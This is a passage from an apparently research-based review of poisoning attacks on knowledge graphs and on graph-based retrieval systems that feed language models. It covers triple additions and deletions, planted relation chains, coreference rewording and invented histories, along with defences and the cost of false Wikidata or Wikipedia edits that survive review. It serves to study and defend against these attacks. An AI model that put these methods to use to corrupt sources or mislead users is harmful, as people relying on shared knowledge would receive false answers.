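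One of their cases shows why deletion works so well on WordNet. The target was the triple linking "feverish" to "pyrexia" as a related word, and the language model chose to delete the reverse link, from "pyrexia" to "feverish". Little else in the graph connected the two words. On FB15k-237, a denser extract from Freebase, chosen deletions left the MRR only 0.01 to 0.12 lower than random deletions did. Random deletions alone lowered it from 1 to between 0.62 and 0.76, so much of the fall probably came from retraining rather than from any attack.

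These results matter for Wikidata, where any ordinary editor can remove a statement. An attacker who wanted a model to stop predicting a true fact might do better by removing a supporting statement than by adding a false one.

### What counts as hard to notice

Zhang and colleagues treated a small number of edits as enough to keep an attack unnoticed. Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, argued that some edits are far more suspicious than others, and gave each added fact an exposure risk:

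risk of a fact = 1 − the model's plausibility score for it.

A moderator might use the prediction model itself to screen new facts, in which case any it scored as implausible would stand out. The risk of a set of additions was measured as either the sum of the individual risks or the largest of them. Deletions were not allowed, on the grounds that they are easy to detect.

In the Adams example, the two measures can disagree. Before the attack, (Douglas Adams, residence, Oxford) missed its tail by 6 units, a very poor fit. The attacker could instead add seven false homes in towns around (1, 5), each of which misses by only 2. Together they move Adams to about (1, 2.56), and the Oxford college still comes out narrowly ahead. If distance is used as a measure of risk, the largest risk falls from 6 to 2, but the sum rises from 6 to 14. A human editor might also be suspicious of a novelist who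 suddenly has eight homes.

Banerjee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find low-risk additions. The program adds facts one at a time until it has used up its risk budget, then gets a reward based on how far the target's score has fallen. They set the budget as a percentage of the risk of earlier attacks. With TransE on WN18, and targets that the model considered very plausible, Hits@10 was 0.75 before any attack. Direct additions chosen by Zhang and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.61. The new program lowered it to 0.60 with 80 percent of that attack's risk and to 0.64 with 70 percent. For less plausible targets, it needed about 90 percent of the risk to match the direct attack.

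A saving of a fifth is modest, and the program had a lot of help. It could look up the target's score after the model had trained on the altered facts, and by default it learned from 100 rounds of trial and error. The owner of a real system is unlikely to retrain it 100 times for an attacker. The risk measure also leaves out most of what a Wikidata reviewer sees, such as whether the statement has a reference and what else the account has edited.

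Attackers can also lower a target fact's score without altering the fact itself, by adding triples that raise the scores of competing decoy facts. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that do this by exploiting regularities the models learn, such as symmetry (if A is married to B, then B is married to A). The attacks based on symmetry worked for every combination of model and dataset tested.

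*MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) is an attack that makes a model predict a chosen false fact without any access to the model. The attacker adds a chain of facts to the graph that suggests the false one. This can work in TransE because relation vectors add up along a path. Suppose "member of" has the vector (1, 1) and "based at" has (1, −1). Their sum is (2, 0), the vector for "educated at". If somebody enters Adams as a member of a student society, and the society as based at the Oxford college, the two steps lead from Adams to that college, so the model will also give a high score to Adams being educated there.

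You and colleagues required the added facts to make sense, so a chain could not link a person to a chemical compound by a relation meant for clubs. They measured stealth by whether the model still worked normally on other queries, and tested the attack against six embedding models. They also showed mathematically that, when the attacker can't see the model, success depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. Plausibility therefore helps this attack succeed, whereas for Banerjee and colleagues it was a restriction that made an attack weaker.

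A chain of sensible-looking statements is worrying for an open graph because it is harder for a patroller to spot than a single absurd one. If the poisoned model answers other queries normally, the attack is hidden from the model's owner, but neither the owner's test nor the model's plausibility score measures whether the edits would get past a person checking recent changes.

### Questions that take several steps

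Some systems use embeddings to answer questions that combine several conditions. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, give the example of a security analyst who asks how to stop malware that targets BusyBox, a software package common in small devices, and floods websites with traffic. The system starts from BusyBox and the flooding attack and computes where in the embedding space the malware linked to each should lie. It combines the two results into one region, applies the relation "mitigated by" to that region, and returns the entities closest to the result.

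The ROAR attack doesn't require the attacker to see the target graph or model. The attacker builds a surrogate graph from public sources and trains a similar model on it. In the experiments, the surrogate contained half of the target graph's facts, or 70 percent for the security graph. The attacker works out which entity positions in the surrogate model would produce the desired answer, then searches for facts that would move entities towards those positions. The attacker could add at most 100 facts, and each had to use a relation that already links things of the same kinds, such as a type of attack and a piece of malware.

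ROAR can also mislead the person writing the query. A malware author might make a program show extra behaviour so that the analyst includes that behaviour in the query and gets a different answer. The experiments allowed two such pieces of false evidence per query.

They tested both methods on four graphs. The security graph had 178,000 entities and combined vulnerability reports with MITRE ATT&CK. The medical graph had 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts. The other two graphs were smaller and came from Freebase and WordNet. For each kind of question, they chose an answer that the model had ranked low and a pattern that should trigger it. The table shows how often the chosen answer reached the top five.

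| Question | Before | Poisoning alone | Misleading queries alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: which vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Security: how to fix it | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Medical: diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Medical: treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| General: Freebase | 0% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| General: WordNet | 0% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

The paper's introduction cites the 97 percent result for medical treatment, the attack's best of six. The worst, for diagnosis, came from the same graph. In the treatment task, the attack made the system suggest throat lozenges for patients with a sore throat, which is a sensible answer. The attack could also promote absurd answers. In the Freebase task, poisoning alone put *The Communist Manifesto* in the top five answers 62 percent of the time for questions about something unrelated to it.

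A planted answer can also reach the top five without being the system's first answer. For treatment, the planted answer's MRR was 0.59 with poisoning alone, so it often came second or lower.

Pushing the right treatments out of the list was harder than getting a wrong one in. When the goal was only to make treatment answers wrong, poisoning alone lowered the share of correct answers in the top five from 78 to 68 percent. Xi and colleagues link this to the graph's structure. Each treatment connects to about 16 diagnoses on average, so many facts support it, while most security fixes connect to a single vulnerability.

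Xi and colleagues considered an attack stealthy if it added few facts, used normal kinds of relations, and had little effect on other questions. Accuracy on questions without the trigger fell by no more than about 5 points. The attack remained effective when the surrogate graph contained at least half of the facts, but became much weaker when the surrogate was very small.

The attacker's guess about the type of model mattered more when the attack relied on poisoning alone. Poisoning alone raised the planted treatment's share of top-five places by 76 points when the surrogate used the same type of embedding as the target, but by 50 points when the types differed. For vulnerabilities, the gain fell from 50 points to 14. An attacker who could only edit a public graph and knew little about the systems trained on it would probably get results closer to the lower figures.

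### Filtering the facts and retraining the model

Xi and colleagues tried two defences against ROAR. The simpler one scores every fact on how well it fits its surroundings and removes the worst-fitting ones before training. On the security graph, raising the share removed from 10 to 30 percent reduced the success of attacks that used only poisoning by 23 points. It also greatly reduced the share of ordinary questions with a correct answer in the top five.

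| Ordinary questions | No filter | 10% of facts removed | 30% of facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security: which vulnerability | 100% | 93% | 72% |
| Medical: diagnosis | 87% | 84% | 67% |
| General: Freebase | 70% | 66% | 48% |

Raising the share of facts removed from the security graph from 10 to 30 percent lowered accuracy by 21 points, almost as much as it lowered the attacker's success. Even at 10 percent, the filter removes nearly 100,000 facts to catch at most 100 false ones. It removes so many true facts partly because it relies on the same kind of fit score that ROAR's attacker uses to choose facts. The planted facts therefore fit well, while many true but unusual facts don't.

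The other defence, adversarial training, adds misleading queries and their correct answers to the training data. This made it harder for an attacker to plant a chosen answer, especially when training used more false evidence than the attack did. It helped much less when the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a specific one, and it gave no protection against poisoned facts alone. That last case matters most for a public graph, where an editor can change the facts but usually not the questions.

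Banerjee and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had studied defences against attacks on knowledge graphs, and newer attack papers still focus on finding weaknesses. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, hope their results will lead to sturdier models but test no defence. They studied an attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy and can see the scores it gives to triples, as some prediction services allow. The attacker sorts the training triples into ten bands by score, picks a band, and replaces the head, relation or tail of some triples in that band with random ones.

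The study covered eight models and five graphs, and altered 2, 4 or 6 percent of the training triples, with six repeats of each setting. On FB15k-237, altering 2 percent lowered MRR by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 4 percent when the triples were picked at random. On WN18RR, one model's MRR fell by 44.5 percent when the attacker altered 6 percent. These comparisons somewhat favour the attack, because the study compared the most damaging of the ten bands with a single random selection.

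They found that corrupting facts with fairly high scores did the most harm in dense graphs. In sparse graphs such as WN18RR, which has about two training facts per entity, corrupting low-scoring facts often did the most harm, because a rare entity has few other facts to fix its position. This suggests that adding true facts about thinly covered entities should make their positions harder to shift, without removing anything from the graph.

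### From test graphs to Wikidata

Wikidata has about 700 times as many entities as ROAR's security graph. The newer studies, by Li and colleagues and by Memariani and colleagues, used even smaller graphs, none with more than 41,000 entities.

Wikidata's size protects it well against an attacker who wants to do general damage. Altering 2 percent of FB15k-237 takes about 5,400 changed triples. Two percent of Wikidata's 16 billion triples would be 320 million, roughly the number of edits that people and bots make to the site in a year. One edit can change several triples, but a campaign of that size would still be impossible to hide.

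Attacks on a single fact work differently. In the example with Adams, the shift depended on how many facts he had, not on how many other people were in the graph. ROAR offers some support for this. Adding 100 facts was more successful in its treatment task than in its WordNet task, even though its medical graph had about 60 times as many facts as its WordNet graph. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, an attacker could probably shift a local politician's item on Wikidata with a few false statements, but the item for Bulgaria would be much harder to shift. The politician's item is also less likely to have semi-protection or a regular editor.

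An outsider, however, would be attacking a model they can't see. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knew the embeddings, and Banerjee and colleagues' attacker could check the score after every attempt, but someone who edits Wikidata usually has neither advantage. Many products don't use embeddings of this kind. The Wikidata Query Service returns stored statements, and systems that fetch triples and pass them to a language model can repeat a false fact without any training on the graph.

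A company that trains on the graph may give poor edits more weight than they deserve, because training data usually consist of triples without their references. A statement with no source then affects an entity's embedding as much as one with three good sources. Keeping only referenced statements would take less computation than ROAR's filter, but it would also remove many true facts, and an attacker can add a reference too.

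All the experiments also assume that the altered graph stays as the attacker left it until training begins. On Wikidata, someone may revert the edits before the company takes its copy. Losing a few might not matter much, since ROAR's combined attack came close to its best results with only 50 facts. But reverts tend to come in batches, because a patroller who finds one false statement can open the account's history and undo the rest. That could remove a whole chain of facts that had looked harmless separately.

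## How added or deleted facts change the answers of question-answering systems

Many question-answering programs look up facts in a knowledge graph each time somebody asks a question, rather than training on the graph. A single false triple can therefore change an answer as soon as the program reads it.

### Two ways to answer from a graph

One way is to translate the question into a formal query. SPARQL is the standard query language for graphs such as Wikidata and DBpedia. For the question "What is the capital of France?", a program might write:

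```
SELECT ?capital WHERE { wd:Q142 wdt:P36 ?capital . }
```

Q142 is France, P36 is the property "capital", and the question mark marks the unknown part of the triple. The database finds every triple that starts with France and "capital" and returns the last value of each, without checking whether it is plausible.

When a system looks up the capital of France with a direct query, the effect of an edit is easy to predict. If somebody replaces Paris with Lyon, the query returns Lyon. If somebody adds Lyon and leaves Paris in place, the query returns both, provided the two statements have the same rank. If somebody deletes Paris without replacing it, the query returns nothing. An AI agent can also write such queries itself, and might not check the results.

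Other question-answering systems use graph-based retrieval. A program picks triples that seem relevant to the question and gives them as text to a language model, which writes the answer. Some programs choose the triples whose meaning is closest to the question's. Others propose a chain of relations that should lead to the answer and then follow it through the graph. For a false triple to change the answer, the program must fetch it and the model must use it. The model may ignore a triple that conflicts with what it learned in training.

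Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, illustrate the danger with the question of which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. The Manchester of the title is a town in Massachusetts, so the right answer is the United States. An attacker adds one triple that links Manchester to England. With the relation names simplified, the program can now follow this chain:

(Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, Manchester)
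(Manchester, located in, England)
(England, part of, United Kingdom)

The language model then answers "United Kingdom". Only the middle triple is false, and it would be true of the better-known Manchester. The two places have separate items on Wikidata, so a reviewer who opened the item would see that it describes the American town, but a language model that receives only the names lacks this information.

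### Twenty added facts per question

Zhao and colleagues tested links of this kind on thousands of questions. Their simulated attacker could add up to 20 triples per question, using only entities and relations already in the graph, but could not delete any. The attacker could read the graph but could not see inside the answering system and did not know the right answers.

GPT-4 first generated five wrong but plausible answers to each question. A smaller language model, trained on the graph, then generated chains of relations that might lead to an answer, such as "nationality" followed by "languages spoken". The attack followed all but the last relation in a chain through existing facts, then added a triple from the entity it reached to one of the wrong answers. It added up to four triples for each wrong answer. If the graph had too few starting points, the attack built the chain through a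 randomly chosen entity instead.

The questions came from two public test sets, WebQSP with 1,628 questions and the harder CWQ with 3,531. Each question has its own extract from Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples, so the planted triples made up less than half a percent of each extract. For comparison, the researchers also added 20 triples per question that linked the question's subject to random entities.

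The table gives the F1 scores of four retrieval methods on WebQSP, in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the system gives).

| Method | Before | Random additions | Chosen additions | Relative loss from chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 46% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 25% |
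| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 12% |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 10% |

Adding random facts did little harm, which suggests that the damage comes from completing a chain rather than from extra facts in general. On CWQ, RoG lost 34 percent of its score, SubgraphRAG 16 percent and GCR 10 percent. The researchers did not run G-retriever on CWQ because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours.

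RoG's score fell mainly because it gave wrong answers alongside right ones. Its precision dropped from 74 to 34 percent, but its recall only from 76 to 64 percent. One question asked which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to government office. Before the attack, RoG answered Spanish. Afterwards it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, and one of the planted triples listed Bachelet's nationality as German. Someone reading the whole list might notice the error, but a voice assistant that read out only the first answer would say "Italian". Across WebQSP, RoG's first answer was right for 80 percent of questions before the attack. After it, the first answer was right for 48 percent and was a planted one for 43 percent.

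Zhao and colleagues also examined retrieval and answering separately for RoG and SubgraphRAG. The programs fetched at least one planted triple for more than 90 percent of the questions, but their language models gave planted answers less often. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer for only about half of the questions for which it had fetched one. When a model used planted answers, they usually made up a large part of its response.

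Two features of the experiment probably helped the attacker. For each question, the programs searched an extract of a few thousand triples, where planted triples competed with far fewer others than they would in the whole of Freebase or Wikidata. The attack also proposed its chains with the same language model that RoG uses to decide which chains to follow, so RoG was likely to follow the planted ones. This may explain part of the gap between RoG and the other methods. An attacker who had to guess how a system searches would probably do less damage.

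Planting more than four triples per wrong answer brought little further gain. The location of false triples seems to matter more than their number. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), a study of retrieval from faulty graphs, reports that plausible false triples near the question's subject led several systems away from the right chain, while the same problems spread across the graph lowered scores more gradually.

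*Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes that companies add plausible false triples to their own private graphs, such as one naming Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*, so that question-answering systems that use a stolen copy give bad answers.

### Whether better language models resist

Zhao and colleagues then kept RoG's retrieved triples the same and changed only the language model that wrote the answer.

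| Model writing the answer | F1 before | F1 after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 22.8 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.5 | 36.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 43% |
| RoG's own model, trained on the graph | 70.3 | 38.1 | 46% |

Zhao and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that models with stronger graph reasoning are also more easily misled. It rests mainly on RoG's own model, which lost the most but still had the highest F1 after the attack. Llama 2, the weakest model at the task, lost nearly as large a share of its score, and Zhao and colleagues themselves call the gaps in robustness marginal. In their table, GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 2 both before and after the attack, but the attack was not much less effective against it.

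A plausible explanation for the proposed pattern is that training a model to follow the graph closely teaches it to rely on retrieved triples more than on its own knowledge, which helps when the graph is right and hurts when it is wrong. GCR, the method whose performance dropped least, uses a graph-trained model to propose answers and a general-purpose model to choose among them.

### Deleting facts instead

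Deleting a triple often leaves a SPARQL query with no answer, but it can also produce a wrong one. A query for the highest mountain in Bulgaria collects all mountains whose country is Bulgaria, sorts them by height and returns the first, Musala. If an editor deletes the triple that places Musala in Bulgaria, the query returns Vihren, which is 11 metres lower. Every remaining fact is true, so a check of the facts behind the answer would find nothing wrong.

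Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *LoSA*, tested how deleting facts affects MST5, a program that translates questions in several languages into SPARQL. They ran it on a 2016 copy of DBpedia and a 2020 copy of Wikidata. They kept 208 of 486 questions, dropping those without a valid query or answer and those whose answer was a date or number rather than an entity.

The attack deleted up to k triples that contained the right answer and used a relation from the query, then ran the query again. The researchers counted a success only if the system returned a different answer, not an empty result. The table shows the success rates.

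| Triples deleted (k) | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 23.1% | 8.9% |

With more than seven deletions, the attack's success rates fell because most of the affected questions got no answer. If empty answers also count as successes, the attack worked on about 70 percent of questions with DBpedia and about 60 percent with Wikidata, a much smaller gap between the two graphs. Wikidata's advantage was mainly that MST5 returned nothing in cases where it would more often have returned a wrong answer with DBpedia. An empty answer is better than a wrong one for the person asking, but either would satisfy an attacker who wants to hide a fact.

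Pokharel and colleagues attribute Wikidata's lower rates to its structure. It has more redundant connections, more alternative names for its entities and a single identifier for each property, whereas DBpedia is sparser and its relations are less standardised. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate these causes because the copies were four years apart, the graphs differ greatly in size, and MST5 has to write different queries for each. Wikidata's rates also fall and then rise again between three and seven deletions, which suggests that chance has a considerable effect on results based on a dozen or two questions.

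The definition of success may also count some answers that are incomplete but true. One of the paper's examples asks for the daughter of the person who discovered radium. Marie Curie had two daughters, Irène and Ève. If the attack deleted only the triple about Irène, the answer would change to Ève, which is still true.

Successful attacks were most common on questions that rank things, combine several conditions or follow family and organisational ties. They were less common on simple lookups, perhaps because deleting France's capital leaves no answer to return, whereas deleting Bulgaria's highest mountain leaves the second-highest. The attack had little effect on other questions, for which the F1 score was 0.985 after three deletions and 0.978 after seven.

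The attack also did not try to identify which deletions would mislead the system most, so a more careful attacker might be more effective.

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, note that most systems that use a language model to search the graph follow existing links and become unreliable when a missing fact breaks the path. Asking the language model to supply the missing fact may introduce an invented one. Their method, which estimates missing links from an embedding of the graph, did better than comparable methods on incomplete versions of three test sets, one of them based on Wikidata. It kept this advantage when they changed the language model, and they conclude that a stronger model alone does not make up for missing facts.

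These gaps did not come from an attacker, who could choose which facts to remove. *MissDiag* (2026) offers a way to measure how much that choice matters, because it tests random gaps separately from gaps next to the answer and gaps in one type of relation.

Deleting triples matters less when a system also keeps the documents behind its graph. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, tested systems that retrieve passages of text along with triples. With Llama 3 8B writing the answers, the average F1 score was 30.8 both before and after random triples were deleted. Rewording the questions to push the relevant passages down the search ranking cut the score to 14.7, and also deleting the triples that connected the evidence cut it only to 13.9. The passages probably still contained many of the facts in the deleted triples, though the reworded questions had already lowered the score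 so much that the deletions could lower it little further.

### Graphs that software builds from text

Many organisations have documents but no graph, and software can build one from the text. Microsoft's GraphRAG splits the text into passages, and a language model lists the entities and relations in each. The software merges these lists into one graph, divides it into groups of closely connected entities, and has the model summarise each group. When a user asks a question, the software gives the relevant summaries to a language model. LightRAG, an open-source alternative, fetches entities, relations and passages directly.

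Anyone who can change the documents can therefore change the graph. If the documents are Wikipedia articles, an attacker only needs to edit Wikipedia. A correction to an article then reaches the graph only when the software processes the text again, as with DBpedia. The graph has no public edit history where an outsider could spot the problem.

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that reword existing text without adding new documents. The first tries to make the system give a particular answer. It finds the part of the graph that matters most to a question, traces it back to a few passages, and has a language model subtly rewrite their facts or tone. In tests on *The Little Prince* and on copies of the Wikipedia articles about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the Japanese asset price bubble, with 20 to 30 questions per document, the attack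 produced the intended answer in 91 percent of cases on average. PoisonedRAG, an earlier method that plants whole passages repeating the question and supplying a false answer, succeeded in 70 percent.

The paper emphasises that 48 changed words out of 94,496 were enough, but that was the smallest number for *The Little Prince*. The average was 155 words for that book, and 325 and 334 for the two Wikipedia articles, or nearly 1 percent of each. Other editors would have a good chance of noticing a change of more than 300 words to a well-known article.

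The second attack changes far fewer words and is meant to damage the whole graph. It targets pronouns and other references that show when two sentences are about the same thing. For example, a text might say, "Douglas Adams studied at Cambridge. He later wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*." If "He" becomes "The humorist", the software may create a separate entity for the humorist, and the graph no longer connects Adams to his book. Both sentences are still true, so a search for false claims would not find the change.

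Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in the article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, and 32 words in *The Little Prince*, lowered the accuracy of GraphRAG's answers from 95 to 50 percent and LightRAG's from 90 to 45 percent. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to references, lowered both only to 85 percent. Each document had so few questions that a single answer moves the score by several points, but that is not enough to explain a 45-point drop.

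The damage to the graph itself is harder to judge. Only 28 percent of the links GraphRAG originally extracted from the war article survived the attack, but some of the others might have disappeared anyway, because a language model can extract somewhat different links each time it reads the same text. Wen and colleagues did not compare the altered graph with a second one built from the original article.

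*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds new text instead. The paper found that a bare false claim often works poorly against these systems, because the software turns it into a small cluster with few links to the rest of the graph, and the search ranks such clusters low. The attack therefore uses a short, dated, invented history that starts with a true fact, continues with plausible later events and ends with the false answer. The true fact links the text to the existing graph, and the dates make the false answer look like the latest development.

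The table gives the percentage of answers that supported the attacker's claim, averaged over three sets of questions. Global search ranks groups of entities, and local search ranks single entities and links.

| System | PoisonedRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 50.3 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 65.3 |
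| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 61.7 |
| Text retrieval without a graph | 79.8 | 79.8 |

Building a graph partly protected the systems, even from an attack designed for graphs. Global search was the hardest to fool because a short planted text is a small part of any large group. Longer planted texts worked better, but the gains were small beyond about 100 words.

Changing the language model that wrote LightRAG's answers made little difference to KEPo's success rate. In local search on a set of story questions, KEPo succeeded in 63 to 64 percent of cases with each of Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. This result is broader than Zhao and colleagues' table because it includes newer models, but it concerns planted text, not triples entered directly.

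### A test on a 2026 model

The most recent test is a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026). It used LightRAG to build a graph from the official guidance on UK building regulations and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to answer 150 questions about it, many of them about exact values such as the width of an escape stair. The hypotheses and their tests were registered before any attack was run.

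The first attack planted five passages per question, each repeating the question and stating a false value. It succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22 percent). The second attack tried to create false relations in the graph around entities mentioned in several parts of the regulations, and succeeded on 22 questions (15 percent). This was contrary to the thesis's prediction that the graph would be the easier target, but the difference was not statistically significant under the thesis's corrected test.

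These rates are much lower than KEPo's, partly because they count only answers that contained the false value and not the right one. The right value was missing from about 60 percent of answers after the first attack and about half after the second. Many users would therefore have received an unhelpful answer even when the attacker's value was absent.

Strict scoring also missed a more convincing kind of deception. In three further cases, He planted a fake notice of a 2026 amendment, much like KEPo's invented histories. All 18 answers repeated the fake value and presented it as current. According to one answer, the 2019 text required a stair 800 mm wide and the amendment had raised this to 900 mm. The scoring could mark this answer correct because it included the 800 mm figure, but a builder would have followed the fake 900 mm requirement. Wrong answers also sounded about as certain as right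 ones. Under attack, accuracy fell by 21.6 points, but the share of firmly worded answers fell by only 4.3.

Some false values reached the model without the passages that contained them. LightRAG stores a short description of each entity and relation, which a language model writes while building the graph, but it doesn't record which documents the descriptions came from. When He removed all planted passages from the search results, a few answers still gave the false value. In the two cases that He examined closely, the false claim was in the descriptions. A bare triple taken from Wikidata also lacks a record of its sources.

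### Private copies and live graphs

All these experiments altered private copies, so no reviewer could object to the changes. On Wikidata, twenty new statements leading to five different wrong answers would give a patroller many chances to notice a problem, and a statement that Bachelet is German would look odd to anyone who knew of her. Some of the planted chains ran through random entities, which a language model may accept more readily than a person would.

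The simulations also simplify how the graphs work. Zhao and colleagues' Freebase extracts have no ranks, so a true value could not be marked as preferred to exclude a planted one. Pokharel and colleagues deleted triples directly from DBpedia, which outsiders can change only by editing Wikipedia.

The Wikidata copy is also old, dating from 2020, before many of today's items and statements existed. MST5, the only system here that anyone tested on Wikidata under attack, just translates questions into queries. The test by He used a model from 2026, but on a graph made from building regulations. No published test appears to measure how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to false statements taken directly from Wikidata.

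Such a test would need to include obscure subjects. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models reject some planted answers because they conflict with what the models learned in training. Training data probably mentions many times that Bachelet comes from Chile, but it may contain nothing about a particular village mayor or small company. The test questions mostly concern well-known people and places, so the results may understate how easily a false fact about a little-known one would change a model's answer.

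## What it costs to make a false edit that lasts

Papers on poisoning often call their attacks cheap, usually because the attacker changes few triples. On a live site the attacker also has to invent a false claim that people will believe, use an account that is allowed to edit the item, and hope nobody reverts the edit before a system reads it.

### Four separate costs

Entering the false triples is usually the easiest part of an attack, even when there are many. Changing one value on Wikidata takes a few clicks, and batch tools can upload many statements at once.

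Making a false fact plausible takes more work, though how much depends on the fact. Swapping Douglas Adams's Cambridge college for its Oxford namesake needs no research, while inventing a whole person or war needs a lot. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied English Wikipedia articles about things that do not exist and found that the successful hoaxes were on average nearly twice as long as legitimate articles.

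Kumar and colleagues found that established users with many earlier edits write most legitimate articles, while hoax authors tend to register an account for the purpose. A new account is therefore a warning sign, and an attacker who wants to look established has to spend time on ordinary, useful edits first. Wikidata's formal requirement for editing semi-protected items is easier to meet than that.

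Even a small rise in effort seems to put off casual vandals. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) reports that vandalism of labels, descriptions and aliases fell around April 2015, when Wikidata redesigned its interface and made it less obvious how to edit them. The redesign was probably the cause. Someone with a reason to deceive a particular system would be less likely to give up because of such a change.

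Finally, the edit may disappear too soon. An attacker whose edits mostly disappear has to repeat the work, which multiplies the effort required.

### Effort per lasting edit

Suppose one attempt takes effort c and has a probability p of still standing when the target system reads the data. The average effort per success is then

cost = c / p.

The effort can be measured in minutes, money or edits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5 percent of timed edits would enter a Wikipedia snapshot, so p = 0.065. With c = 1 edit, an attacker would need 1 / 0.065, or about 15 edits per success on average. Fifteen attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a 95 percent chance would take 45.

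The probability p that a false edit is present when the target system reads it depends on how that system gets its data. An edit aimed at a snapshot has to be present only when the snapshot is taken, while an edit aimed at a voice assistant that reads live data has to be present when somebody asks the relevant question.

The formula also needs to include the edits required to qualify an account. Suppose the target is semi-protected, so the attacker first makes 50 ordinary edits. If the account survives every failed attempt, the attacker needs 50 + 15, or about 65 edits. If administrators block the account after each failure, the attacker has to start over each time and needs 51 / 0.065, or about 785 edits. Blocking therefore adds far more edits than the entry requirement does by itself.

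All these calculations treat attempts as independent, with the same odds of success, which makes altering one particular page look easier than it is. Suppose a timed edit had a 12 percent chance of lasting on half of all pages and a 1 percent chance on the other half. The average chance would still be 6.5 percent, but an attacker would need about 8 attempts on an easier page and 100 on a harder one, an average of 54 rather than 15.

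However, when a revert undid an edit older than the latest one, Carlini and colleagues underestimated how long the bad edit had lasted, so bad edits probably last somewhat longer than they estimated.

### Why failures come in groups

Editors also tend to find false edits several at a time. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008), a philosopher at the University at Albany, planted small errors in articles about philosophers in November and December 2007 and counted how many were corrected within 48 hours. The raw data, in Magnus's *Fibs in Wikipedia*, list 36 false claims in 35 articles, including that Immanuel Kant's poetry was much admired and that Alan Turing had gout and propped his leg on the workbench while assembling circuits.

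Magnus tried to leave little that would connect his edits, according to *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008), a summary of the study. Editors still connected some of them. Within 45 minutes, one editor removed the claims about Carl Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas in the order Magnus had entered them. Five hours after Magnus entered another batch, an editor removed the claim about George Santayana and then the next two, about Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green. In a third run, an editor removed claims about John Stuart Mill and Søren Kierkegaard within ten minutes and sent increasingly stern warnings to the address that had made the edits. When Magnus added a different false claim to Mill's article an hour and a half later, the same editor removed it and sent a "final warning". These three runs account for at least nine of the 15 claims that editors removed.

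If a whole batch survives or is reverted together, fifteen edits have the same 6.5 percent chance of lasting as one. The attacker's actual odds lie somewhere between that and what they would be if each edit's survival were independent, and they get worse as the batch grows.

Carlini and colleagues note that restoring a false claim after each revert raises the odds that a snapshot includes it, but each repetition also gives an administrator a better reason to protect the page or block the account. Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing* describes a persistent user in Canadian politics. In 2020 an account named VirtualVisionary added a section on controversies to the article about John Horgan, the premier of British Columbia, and removed controversies from the article about his rival Andrew Wilkinson. Another editor quickly removed the new section. Several editors reverted the account's later edits,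 and the account was then warned and threatened with a block.

### How long false edits last

The largest set of survival times comes from Kumar and colleagues, who collected 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles in a process called patrol. They reach 80 percent of new articles within an hour and 95 percent within a day. The study measured the time from this check until someone flagged the article as a hoax.

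| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

Nearly all hoaxes that get caught are caught early. A hoax that lasted one day had a 90 percent chance of lasting another day, a 50 percent chance of lasting another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting another year. The longer a hoax survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. An article on an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years before somebody exposed it in 2012.

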